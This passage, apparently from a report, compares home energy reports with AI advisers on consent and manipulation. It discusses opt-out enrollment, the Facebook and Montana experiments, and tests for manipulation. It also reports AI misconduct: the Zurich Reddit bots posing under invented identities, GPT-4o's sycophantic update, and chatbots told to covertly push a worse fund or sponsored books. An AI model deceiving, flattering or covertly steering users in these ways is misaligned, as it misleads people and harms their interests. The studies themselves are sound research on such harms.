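The AI trials differ in whose goal they served. Li and colleagues wanted the Beijing students to save electricity, and the fall in consumption does not show whether the students were glad to save it. The Texas homeowners had a clearer interest of their own, because an appeal could lower their taxes. But filing takes time, so more filings benefit the homeowners only if enough appeals succeed. The Kenyan owners presumably wanted their businesses to do better, which the trial measured, but some ended up worse off.

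The most direct evidence is from Luettgau and colleagues. Most participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but as a group they reported no lasting gain in well-being over people who had chatted about hobbies. Similarly, a household can save gas and regret it.

Researchers could adapt Allcott and Kessler's price list to AI. After three months with a health or money coach, each user would choose between three more months of coaching and various sums of cash. Some of the choices would test whether the user would pay to stop the coaching. The answers would be harder to interpret than those about letters, because a user who can get similar advice free from another chatbot will offer little for this one, however much it has helped. A user might also pay for pleasant company or agreement.

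Someone who has come to depend on an AI coach to make decisions may pay a lot to keep it, yet wish they had never started using it. Allcott and Kessler measured what people would pay for only the second winter of reports, and a similar measure for an AI coach would show only the value of continuing to use it. To measure the value of starting, a trial would need to randomly assign some people to go without the coach from the beginning. Researchers could then compare the two groups' sleep, debts or whatever else the users had said they wanted to improve, the time and money they had spent on improving it, and how satisfied they were with their lives.

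## What consent the programs asked for

Utilities send households home energy reports without asking first, and households have to contact the utility to opt out. About 2% did so at the three utilities that Allcott and Rogers studied, and Sussman and colleagues give 2% or less as the usual figure.

Default enrollment let the programs grow quickly. Sussman and colleagues cite a comparison at three utilities, where the reports reached 31 to 148 times as many customers as other efficiency programs. People usually look for a rebate on a new furnace only after the old one breaks, but a utility can send a letter to almost anyone at once.

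Opt-out enrollment also made the trials easier to interpret. The utility could draw its treatment and control groups from nearly all eligible customers instead of volunteers, who may care more about energy than other customers do. So few households left that their leaving barely affected the results.

Allcott and Rogers kept using the electricity bills of households that had opted out of the letters, so leaving the program did not remove a household from the study. Control households had even less say, since they received no letters to refuse and had no reason to suspect that anyone was studying their bills.

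### What a low exit rate shows

A 2% exit rate would be good evidence of consent if everyone knew they could leave and leaving took no effort. Knittel and Stolper note that it is unclear how many of the New England customers knew. The exit rate depends on two things:

share who leave = share who know they can × share of those who choose to

If every household knows how to stop the letters, a 2% exit rate means that 2% object enough to do so. If only one in ten knows, 20% of the informed households left. The share who object among the other households is probably below 20%, since people who dislike the letters are more likely to find out how to stop them.

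Staying in the program shows only that a household did not find the letters annoying enough to call the utility and cancel. Throwing a letter away takes a few seconds, while contacting a utility may take much longer, so a household can dislike the reports and reasonably do nothing. At Central Hudson, a third of survey respondents preferred not to get the reports even for free, yet almost nobody had canceled.

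A utility could measure how much the exit rate depends on awareness and effort by enclosing a prepaid cancellation card with a random half of its letters. If the card raised the share of households that left from 2% to 15%, the original 2% would be weak evidence of what customers wanted. If the card barely changed the share, default enrollment would be easier to defend.

### Rhode Island reconsiders the default

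The alternative is opt-in enrollment, in which only people who ask for the reports get them. Sussman and colleagues write that Rhode Island Energy, the state's main utility, has sought to move toward opt-in enrollment. They expect opt-in programs to save less energy in total but more per participant.

The table compares the two approaches for a utility with 100,000 homes that each use 30 kWh a day. It assumes that reports cost $7 per home a year, as in New England, and save 1% on average when everyone gets them. For the opt-in program, it assumes that 10% of homes join and save 3% each, but these two figures are only illustrative.

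| | Everyone by default | 10% opt in |
|---|---|---|
| Homes getting reports | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Saving per participating home | 0.3 kWh a day | 0.9 kWh a day |
| Total saving | 30,000 kWh a day | 9,000 kWh a day |
| Yearly cost of reports | $700,000 | $70,000 |
| Cost per kWh saved | 6.4 cents | 2.1 cents |

On these assumptions, the opt-in program saves less than a third as much energy as the default program, but each kWh saved costs a third as much. It would keep that cost advantage as long as recruiting the 10,000 homes cost less than about $140,000 a year. To match the default program's total saving, each home that joined would have to cut its use by 10%.

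The assumption that volunteers save more could also be wrong. Heavy users respond most to the letters, but low users were especially likely to join the rewards program that List, Metcalfe and colleagues tested. An opt-in program might attract thrifty households that enjoy reading about their low use but have little left to cut.

An opt-in program mails reports only to people who asked for them. But some people who would have liked the reports will never sign up because of inertia, which is also why people who dislike them rarely cancel in an opt-out program. So neither program's enrollment rate is a good measure of what people want.

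Opt-in enrollment also makes a program harder to evaluate. Comparing people who join with people who don't would confuse the effect of the reports with differences between the groups. The utility could instead make a random half of the volunteers wait a year, which works well but disappoints people who have just asked for the reports. Or it could invite a random half of all its customers and compare everyone invited with everyone else. In the example, this would shrink the average effect to 0.09 kWh a day, smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 kWh in a simple comparison of more than 70,000 homes.

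As a first change, Rhode Island Energy's *2026 Energy Efficiency Plan* (2025), a draft for the state's regulator and its advisers, replaced the mailed letters with emails. According to the Rhode Island Public Utilities Commission's *Order 25582*, the email program would need about 32% of the previous budget and produce about 70% of the energy savings, so it would save more than twice as much energy per dollar. An email can include an unsubscribe link, which makes leaving easier, but sending emails by default is still opt-out enrollment.

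The utility's first draft of its plan for 2027 to 2029 then dropped the reports. The EEC Consultant Team's *Comments on the First Draft of the 2027-2029 Three-Year Energy Efficiency Plan* (2026), written for the state's Energy Efficiency Council, objected that the reports are cheap, contribute to the savings and lead customers to other programs. It recommended keeping them until a version based on smart meters could replace them.

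The company has also launched a free app that shows customers their energy use in real time and identifies which appliances are drawing power (Wright, 2026, *As utility rates rise, a new app helps Rhode Islanders track energy*). Customers have to install the app, so it is closer to opt-in feedback. The app trial in Hanoi suggests that this could reduce the effect, because better information there did nothing for people who did not look at it.

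### The safeguards around the letters

Households had no say in advance, but others could object on their behalf. The Rhode Island Public Utilities Commission held a three-day hearing on the 2026 plan in December 2025 and took written and in-person public comments. Before the hearing, it sent the utility seven sets of questions. A state agency that represents customers sent five more sets and recommended approval, while the Energy Efficiency and Resource Management Council voted unanimously not to endorse the plan. The commission made its decision on December 23, and its written order is dated January 16, 2026 (*Docket No. 25-37-EE*).

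This process gives customers some protection, but it is mostly about money. The law requires efficiency plans to be cost-effective, reliable, prudent and environmentally responsible. The order covers the home energy reports in a few lines about their cost and savings, and the commission warns that it did not have time to examine every program in the plan. A regulator can approve a program under these tests without asking whether the recipients want it.

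Outside firms usually evaluate the savings, which makes it hard for a utility to exaggerate them. Independent researchers provide another check when a company lets them see its data. Opower gave Allcott and Rogers data under a nondisclosure agreement that let the company review the paper before publication, but only for factual accuracy. The researchers also agreed not to name the three utilities directly, so a customer who read the study could not easily tell whether it included their home.

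Rules on meter data limit what else a utility can do with it. Daily readings can show when a family is on vacation, and readings every 15 minutes can show when people get up or use particular appliances. Allcott and Rogers say that privacy concerns make such detailed data especially hard for researchers to get. In 2018 a US appeals court held, in a case against Naperville, Illinois, that a public utility's collection of 15-minute readings was a search under the Constitution. The court allowed the collection because the city was using the data to run its grid, not to investigate crimes.

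Under privacy rules that California's utility regulator adopted in 2011, a utility and its contractors can use detailed meter data to send bills, run the grid or operate an approved efficiency program without the customer's consent. They need the customer's written permission to use it for an unrelated purpose, such as marketing. So a utility in California can send Opower reports without individual consent, but it would need consent to sell the same data to an air-conditioner company.

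Customers can also change a program by complaining. Sacramento's first reports showed heavy users a sad face, but the utility removed it after a few customers got upset, according to CBSM. It kept the happy faces, including two for the thriftiest 20% of households. The utility had tested the text and graphics in home interviews lasting several hours before it sent the reports.

The utility removed the sad face because some customers felt insulted. Removing it may have reduced savings. In San Marcos, heavy users who got a sad face cut their use slightly more than those who got only the comparison, although the difference was too small to be reliable. The utility's decision was reasonable, but it depended on complaints, so a customer who felt ashamed and said nothing would not have influenced it.

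### When researchers can do without consent

Medical and psychological researchers normally have to explain a study to people and ask them to take part. In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply similar standards to their other research. An ethics committee called an institutional review board can waive consent if the study meets these conditions:

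- The risk is minimal, meaning that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If the study uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
- The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers tell people about the study afterward.

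A utility that tests its own letters with its customers' money is generally outside the Common Rule, though university researchers who analyze the results may need approval from their university's review board. Judged by the rule's conditions for waiving consent, a home energy report does well on risk. Asking for consent would also have changed the study, because it would have limited the sample to volunteers and told the control group that someone was watching. Failing to inform customers afterward, the last condition, is harder to excuse. When a trial ends, a utility could easily print a note on the bill saying that it had compared customers' energy use and what it had found.

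The economist John List defends running natural field experiments without consent on similar grounds, in a 2008 letter to the journal Science, *Informed Consent in Social Science*, and in later work. He argues that some questions cannot be answered if people know about the study. For example, a car dealer who knows researchers are looking for racial discrimination will probably treat everyone alike that day. But List thinks the case for going without consent is strongest when a study leaves participants better off, benefits society, keeps them anonymous and treats them fairly, and that a review board should weigh the study's benefits against its drawbacks.

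Most of the energy trials meet these conditions fairly well, but the first, that participants are better off, is less certain than it looks. The average household at Central Hudson valued the reports, but some households would have paid to avoid them. Participants may therefore be better off as a group even though many of them are not, and the researchers included those people without their consent.

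### Facebook's emotion study

Two disputes in 2014 tested these arguments in public. The first was about the Facebook experiment that Yeung discusses, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users' news feeds and some negative posts from another's. The 689,003 people in the study did not know about it.

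The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and used negative words slightly more often. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect of a home energy report.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research". That claim is weak because few people read such policies, and agreeing to let a company use their data is different from agreeing to let it try to change their mood. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked during the study, decided that its review board did not need to examine the study because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had seen only the results. The journal later published a note of concern that the study may not have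 fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

A review board might still have approved the experiment. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew which version of the feed was better for them. Some earlier research suggested that reading about friends' happy lives makes people feel worse. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, and five colleagues argued in Nature that the study was not an egregious breach of ethics. They warned that the outcry would lead companies to keep experimenting but stop publishing the results.

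The warning is plausible, but it does not excuse Facebook from the last condition for a waiver. Telling users a week later would not have affected the results and would have burdened the company very little. The small average effect is not fully reassuring either, because Facebook did not exclude people with depression, and an average over hundreds of thousands of users could hide a larger effect on a few of them.

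### The Montana election mailers

The second dispute was over mailers that political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth sent to about 100,000 Montana voters in October 2014 to see whether information about candidates would affect turnout. The mailers placed candidates in the officially nonpartisan state supreme court elections on a scale from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney as reference points. The mailers carried the state seal and the title "2014 Montana General Election Voter Information Guide", with the names of the universities in small print.

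The presidents of Dartmouth and Stanford apologized to Montana's voters. The state's election regulator later found that the universities had broken campaign law by failing to register and report their spending. Dartmouth's review board had approved the project, but Stanford's had not reviewed it.

Reading such a mailer carries little risk, so a board that considers only the risk to each participant might see little wrong with it. The candidates and the other voters had the most at stake. If the mailers had changed 1% of the recipients' votes, those 1,000 votes would have been enough to decide a close race. Even the recipients' consent would not have solved this problem, because they could not consent for everyone else in Montana.

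The seal made the problem worse, because a voter who took the mailer for an official guide would have trusted it for the wrong reason. A household that gets a home energy report, by contrast, knows the report comes from its utility and can judge the advice accordingly. List's argument does not support using the seal, because the researchers could have tested the same information without making it look official.

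### Do people object to the policy or the experiment?

Public anger about an experiment may not show that it harmed anyone. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues described decisions in areas such as health care, development aid and workplace policy to 5,873 people in 16 studies. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director printed the checklist on the doctors' badges, some that the director put it on a poster, and some that patients were randomly assigned to one or the other to compare the results.

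People often rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy, although every patient in it got something the raters considered acceptable. Meyer and colleagues also found this pattern among people with scientific training. If they are right, an organization may attract less criticism for imposing an untested policy on everyone than for testing whether it works.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *The minimum mean paradox* that arithmetic alone could produce this result. Suppose half the people rate the badge 5 out of 5 and the poster 3, while the other half do the opposite. Both policies average 4. If each person rates the experiment the same as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 3. It then seems less popular than either policy, even though nobody objects to random assignment. In a separate study of experiments by companies, Mislavsky and colleagues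 found that people disliked an experiment no more than its worst condition.

This explanation could account for some of Meyer and colleagues' results, because different people rated the policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) therefore asked the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, they report that many people rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. So some people do object to experiments as such, though the averages in the original studies may exaggerate how many.

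These findings are a reason not to treat an outcry as proof of wrongdoing, but they do not show that people's objections are mistaken. Someone may think it disrespectful for a hospital to choose their treatment at random without telling them, even if either treatment would have been fine. The findings also do not apply well to Montana, where many people would have objected to the mailer even if every voter had received it.

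### AI comments on Reddit

In the best-known AI case, from 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in ordinary online debates. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without revealing that an AI had written them, although the forum's rules required disclosure.

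Some comments claimed false identities, including a male survivor of rape, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. They argued that a realistic test required people not to know about it, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

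The researchers' argument has the same form as List's, but their study meets his conditions poorly. People visit the forum to have their views challenged, so a good counterargument from an AI might have benefited some of them, but that does not justify inventing a rape survivor to make it more persuasive. A member who replied with their own experience would have been confiding in an invented person.

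The claim that there was no other way is also doubtful. OpenAI had already tested its models on posts from the same forum by having them write replies offline and asking paid raters to compare these with human replies. That method can show, without deceiving anyone, how convincing the arguments are, though not how people behave in a real debate. A forum could also agree to a study in advance and warn its members that some comments in the coming months would come from an AI. People might become more suspicious, which would affect the results somewhat, but members who objected could stay away.

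The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaints, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The university also said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. Coordinating with communities addresses a harm that individual consent leaves out, because an experiment can harm a whole forum by making its members wonder whether they are talking to people. But one university's policy does not bind companies or anonymous operators who want to run similar experiments.

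### What chatbot users agree to

People who use ChatGPT or Claude know that they are talking to an AI, so the companies that run them do not need the deception used in Zurich. But users rarely know whether they are in an experiment. Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a different version of a product. OpenAI's 2025 privacy policy lists conducting research and improving its services among its uses of personal data. Users agree to this in general terms when they sign up, much as Facebook's users agreed to its data policy.

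The privacy choices that companies offer are mainly about whether conversations can be used to train future models. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, with the permission already switched on. This is opt-out enrollment again, though users at least saw the question. Refusing limits how the company uses what a person types, but doesn't affect which version of the chatbot answers them or whether the company compares their behavior with other people's.

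An update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025 shows why that matters. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it to everyone. Within days, the company began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions.

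Customers of Sacramento's utility complained about the sad face, and the utility learned that they found it unpleasant. Complaints are less likely to expose flattery, because people may enjoy being flattered. The users in OpenAI's test could not have objected to an effect they had not noticed, and their approval made the update look better than it was.

### Which safeguards could carry over

Some of the protections around energy reports would be easier to provide to users of AI advisers. A chatbot can tell people about a test on the screen where it took place, whereas a utility has to print and mail a notice. A chatbot could also let users opt out of experiments on advice about health, money or relationships. Perhaps few would do so, which would again be weak evidence that the rest had agreed, but the option would protect those who strongly object.

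California's rule for meter data could be extended to AI too. A company could use what someone says about their debts to answer their question and keep the service working, but would need separate permission to use it for advertising or to test which arguments persuade people to borrow. These uses would be harder to separate than they are for electricity, because a test of which arguments persuade people may also test which explanations are clear.

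Chatbots have no close counterpart to public approval in advance. A utility has a local monopoly and pays for its reports with its customers' money, so a state commission can refuse to let it go ahead. Chatbot users have an advantage over a monopoly's customers because they can choose their chatbot and leave it. But they can leave only after noticing a problem, while a commission can ask questions before the utility sends any reports. Still, a hearing for every change to a chatbot would be impractical, because companies change chatbots far more often than utilities redesign reports.

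Outside evaluators of the energy programs also compare customers who receive reports with customers who do not, and regulators see the results. An AI company's A/B test usually compares two versions of the same adviser, so it cannot measure how people would fare with no adviser at all. The company also chooses what to measure and whether to publish the results.

A regulator could ask a company to withhold one new feature, such as weekly check-ins about a user's health, from a random 1% of users for six months and let outsiders compare the groups. For a chatbot with a billion users, that would be 10 million people, more than in the 111 early Opower trials combined. Some of them would use a similar feature elsewhere, which would make the measured effect smaller. The company would also be experimenting on people to protect them, and Meyer and colleagues' findings suggest that some would object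 to that more than to getting the untested feature. Telling users about the comparison when they sign up, and publishing the results, would partly answer that objection without giving the outcome away in advance.

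## When steering counts as manipulation

Whether people consented to an influence is a separate question from whether it was manipulative. Someone can agree to use a chatbot that then plays on their fears, and a household can get a letter it never asked for that contains only facts. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for manipulation, which give the same result in extreme cases, such as subliminal images, but different results for some of the things an AI adviser might do.

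### Four tests

Thaler and Sunstein borrowed a publicity test from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. A utility could publicly defend comparing neighbors to save energy, but it could hardly defend picking unusually thrifty neighbors to make everyone else look wasteful.

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) concludes that a watchful person must be able to notice each instance of an influence, even if the method has been announced. He imagines a government that inserts subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television program. Thaler and Sunstein object to this even if the government announces it, because viewers cannot see the pictures and so cannot monitor how the government uses them. In a cafeteria that puts the fruit first, a watchful customer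 can see the order of the food and work out the reason for it.

Bovens requires that ordinary people be able to detect the influence, not just experts with special equipment. This protects those who never wanted the government to nudge them. He does not require a sign beside the fruit explaining the arrangement, because nudges "work best in the dark" and a sign might weaken the effect.

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. By this definition, bill reminders and energy-efficiency labels are normally not manipulative, because they only give people facts. Subliminal advertising is completely manipulative, and a vivid sales pitch for a mortgage may be partly so. Even a true label can be manipulative if it makes one feature of a product seem far more important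 than it is. A common sign of manipulation is that people justifiably feel betrayed when they find out about it.

Barnhill (2016) questions whether this definition covers every case. Some responses, such as finding someone attractive, do not normally involve deliberation, and it seems possible to manipulate those too.

Sunstein's more recent account, summarized in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, describes manipulation as trickery, including hiding crucial information, that prevents people from deliberating. The change matters for chatbots, which can reason with someone at length while leaving out a fact that person needs. In an interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein gave the rise of AI and algorithms as a reason for rethinking the definition.

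The fourth test is whether the influence is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which appeals openly to people's judgment, and from coercion, which takes away their acceptable options. Manipulation covertly exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it does not require a lie. For example, Uber's app might tell a driver who is trying to log off that they are $10 away from earning $330. The message is accurate feedback about the driver's behavior, but the target is arbitrary and uses people's fixation on goals to keep the driver working.

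However, some influence seems manipulative without being hidden. Sunstein gives the example of a father who urges his adult child to visit by saying that raising the child wasn't always fun and that he may not live much longer. The child can see exactly what the father is doing and may give in anyway. An AI coach that claimed to be heartbroken whenever its user skipped a run would be similar. Both could count as manipulation under Sunstein's test, but they are hard to classify that way under the hidden-influence account.

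### Rules for practitioners

Governments that use nudges have turned such ideas into working rules. In 2011 a House of Lords committee that had examined the British government's attempts to change people's behavior wanted the government either to tell people about an intervention directly or to make sure a perceptive person could work out what was happening. The second option is close to Bovens's test. The committee also expected interventions to be proportionate to the problem, and doubted that nudges would achieve much on their own.

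The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published good practice principles for behavioral science in 2022. The principles set out ethical questions for officials to consider at each stage of a project. They are meant to prompt reflection, not to serve as a test of whether a given nudge is acceptable.

Leonhard Lades and Liam Delaney's FORGOOD framework is a checklist of seven considerations:

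- **Fairness:** whether the policy has unwanted effects on how benefits and burdens are shared
- **Openness:** whether it is open or hidden and manipulative
- **Respect:** whether it respects people's autonomy, dignity, privacy and freedom of choice
- **Goals:** whether its goals are good and legitimate
- **Opinions:** whether people accept its aims and methods
- **Options:** whether a better policy exists
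- **Delegation:** whether the organization has the right and the ability to nudge people

Only the openness test is directly about hidden influence, so a nudge can pass it and still be a bad idea. Delegation is a particular problem for AI advisers. State regulators give utilities the job of saving energy, but a company that runs a chatbot has no such mandate. Users give the company some authority when they ask for help, but only to pursue the goals they have in mind.

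Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that a nudge that passes the publicity test may still be unacceptable. They also consider whether it works through automatic or reflective thinking, and whether people can see its purpose. This gives officials more to judge, and in all these schemes the people judging a nudge are often the ones who designed it.

### Do nudges work after disclosure?

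Two studies suggest that nudges can still work when people are told about them, which gives organizations less reason to hide them. In 2015, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life medical care. The form had one option already selected, and the researchers told people that this default might influence them. The default still affected their choices. In 2018, Bruns and colleagues used real money, with a default that encouraged people to give €8 of a €10 payment to climate protection. Telling people that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference to how much they gave.

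Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed these and later experiments and found the same result in nearly all of them. Among the experiments on defaults with real stakes, there was one exception, in which disclosure reduced the share of people who donated from 62% to 50%. A few experiments tested messages about what other people do, which are the most similar to home energy reports. Disclosure usually made no difference to these messages either, though it weakened one in an experiment with lotteries.

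Michaelsen warns against reading too much into this, because many participants did not understand the disclosures. In several studies, about half or fewer answered simple questions about them correctly. Others noticed the nudge without a disclosure. In one pair of studies, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without a message pointing it out, compared with almost 60% with one.

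Such a small difference in awareness could hide a real effect. Suppose a default raises donations by 20 percentage points among people who do not notice it, but by only 10 points among people who do. With the shares above, the average effects would be:

without disclosure: 0.33 × 10 + 0.67 × 20 = 16.7 points

with disclosure: 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 20 = 14.0 points

An experiment would find a drop of only 2.7 points, which is easy to miss, even though noticing the default halved its effect.

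The researchers also usually benefited from the nudge. A common task was to answer extra survey questions without pay, and in one disclosure, the researchers said that answering would help them meet their objectives. Participants from online panels depend on researchers to approve their work, so they may have treated the disclosure as a request. The stakes were mostly low. The trials therefore suggest that disclosing a mild, uncontroversial nudge does little to weaken it, but they are much weaker evidence about high-stakes choices.

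### A chatbot and two index funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which the choice had a right answer. Of the 3,700 people whose data were analyzed, 2,300 were investors who chose between two index funds, and the rest played banks or human advisers. Each investor decided how much to put into a fund in each of six periods before seeing what the funds charged. One fund took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%.

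Both funds tracked the same index, so the market multiplied whatever was left after the purchase fee by the same amount. For someone investing x units a period, the final values were:

fund A = (x − 2) × 0.91 × market growth

fund B = (x − 6) × 0.97 × market growth

Fund A was better for anyone who invested up to 66 units a period, and fund B was better for anyone who invested more. For example, someone who invested 45 units kept 39.1 before growth in fund A and 37.8 in fund B, while someone who invested 100 kept 89.2 in fund A and 91.2 in fund B. Market performance didn't change which fund was better, so an investor's attitude to risk didn't either.

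Of the investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Those who received advice exchanged messages with an adviser whom the researchers had randomly assigned to promote one of the funds. The table shows how many of the advised investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
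| Chatbot, bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model. When Greubel and colleagues asked it to identify the better fund without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. It therefore gave bad advice because of its instructions, not because it couldn't do the sums. The researchers gave it no persuasion tactics, and it mostly argued about fees, as an honest adviser would.

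Knowing how to choose gave people little protection. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. People also gave little sign that anything was wrong, rating their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 for the bad advice and 4.08 for the good advice.

The disclosure told investors that a bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus depending on the investor's choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the disclosure raised correct choices by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −7 to +9. At the top of that range, it would have undone about three tenths of the 29-point drop the chatbot had caused.

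But the disclosure left out which fund paid the bank, so investors knew they had a reason to be suspicious but not which recommendation to suspect. Naming the fund might have worked better.

### When an unchanged choice is good news

In both the default trials and the fund experiment, people learned about an influence and kept doing what it encouraged. For a default that encourages donations, this is reassuring because it suggests that an organization can disclose the nudge without making it useless, and that people who know about it do not mind enough to resist.

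In the fund experiment, the same result is alarming because investors who followed the bad advice were certain to end up with less money. They were presumably trying to pick the better fund, so their choice shows that the disclosure failed to protect them, not that they approved of the outcome.

Disclosure can give people a chance to object and help them tell good advice from bad. When behavior stays the same, researchers can't tell whether disclosure helped people judge the advice unless they know whether the choice was good for the person. The fund experiment had a right answer built in, but the donation trials did not. Someone who knowingly gave away €8 may have been glad to, or may have misunderstood the message, so the donation trials are less reassuring than they first appear.

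A useful disclosure would weaken bad advice more than good advice. In the fund experiment, such a disclosure would have kept correct choices near 87% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and raised them toward 64% when it promoted the worse one. Making people distrust the chatbot would not have achieved this. Without a disclosure, an average of 60.8% of chatbot users chose correctly across the two cases, slightly below the rate for people who had no advice. A bank that earns more from its worse fund would promote that fund more than half the time, so its customers would do even worse.

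### Which disclosures help

Telling people which product has a sponsor does not always work either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book to receive from a catalog. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
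| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% |

The share was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels. That difference could be due to chance, but the data would also fit a reduction of 12 points. Ignoring the labels was not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, and those books were on average as good as the others. But some people did mind the sponsorship. Participants could swap their book for $1, and after the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had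 seen the labels.

A fuller disclosure had a clear effect on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that represented a campaign for a particular policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that an AI had generated the content. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot.

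A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This cut the shift in half, to 6.3 points. People also argued back more and judged the campaign more harshly. The order to hide the aim may have caused much of the distrust, but the experiment did not test the parts of the disclosure separately. The policy questions also had no right answer, so nobody can tell whether people judged the arguments better or just became more suspicious of all of them.

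One explanation that fits the results is that people need to know which way an adviser is pushing and how. Even then, they may not change their choice if they like what the adviser is offering.

### The tests applied to three cases

The table applies the four tests to a home energy report, an AI adviser that pursues its user's stated goal, and an AI adviser with an undisclosed sponsor.

| Test | Home energy report | Adviser pursuing the user's goal | Adviser with an undisclosed sponsor |
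|---|---|---|---|
| Could the organization defend it openly? | Yes | Yes, if the methods are fair | It could defend having a sponsor, but not hiding one |
| Could a watchful person notice each instance? | Yes | They can see the advice, but not what it leaves out | Rarely |
| Does it engage reflection? | Mostly | Depends on the method | Often, but without a crucial fact |
| Is the influence hidden? | No | Usually not | Yes |

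The energy report does well on these tests, because customers can see the comparison it makes and regulators discuss the programs in public. Sunstein's test raises the most doubt, because a neighbor's electricity use is not in itself a reason to use less, and some heavy users feel guilty or pressured. Even so, this is at most mild manipulation. Utilities could be more open by stating in the letter that the state requires them to save energy.

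An adviser's steering is easier to justify when it serves the user's own goal. Bovens finds nudges less worrying when they help people do what they want overall, such as eating fewer cream puffs, and sees little to object to when people choose to be nudged. Someone who asks a chatbot to nag them about exercise has agreed to the nagging. But a good goal does not justify every method. A coach that invented a heart condition to get its user running would be manipulating them, even if they had asked for help running.

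The undisclosed sponsor is the clearest case of manipulation, but the advice can look reasonable. The chatbot in the fund experiment gave people arguments about fees to think about, so it might seem to have engaged their reflection under Sunstein's 2015 test. The later account handles this case better because the chatbot's instructions were crucial information that people weren't given.

Watching for bias does little to protect users from a hidden sponsor. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, only 22% of readers noticed any bias when the persuasive chatbot had no labels, and only 15% did when it was instructed to be subtle. Unlike Bovens's cafeteria customer, who can see all the food at once, a chatbot user cannot compare the conversation with what the chatbot would have said without a sponsor.

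An outside investigator could make that comparison. Suppose a chatbot should recommend each of two equally good products half the time, but recommends the sponsor's product 60% of the time. A user who gets one recommendation can't detect the bias. An investigator who asks 1,000 times would see the sponsor's product recommended about 600 times, when an unbiased chatbot would recommend it 500 times, give or take about 16. Bovens thought it important that ordinary people be able to notice the influence themselves, which may be too much to expect with chatbots.

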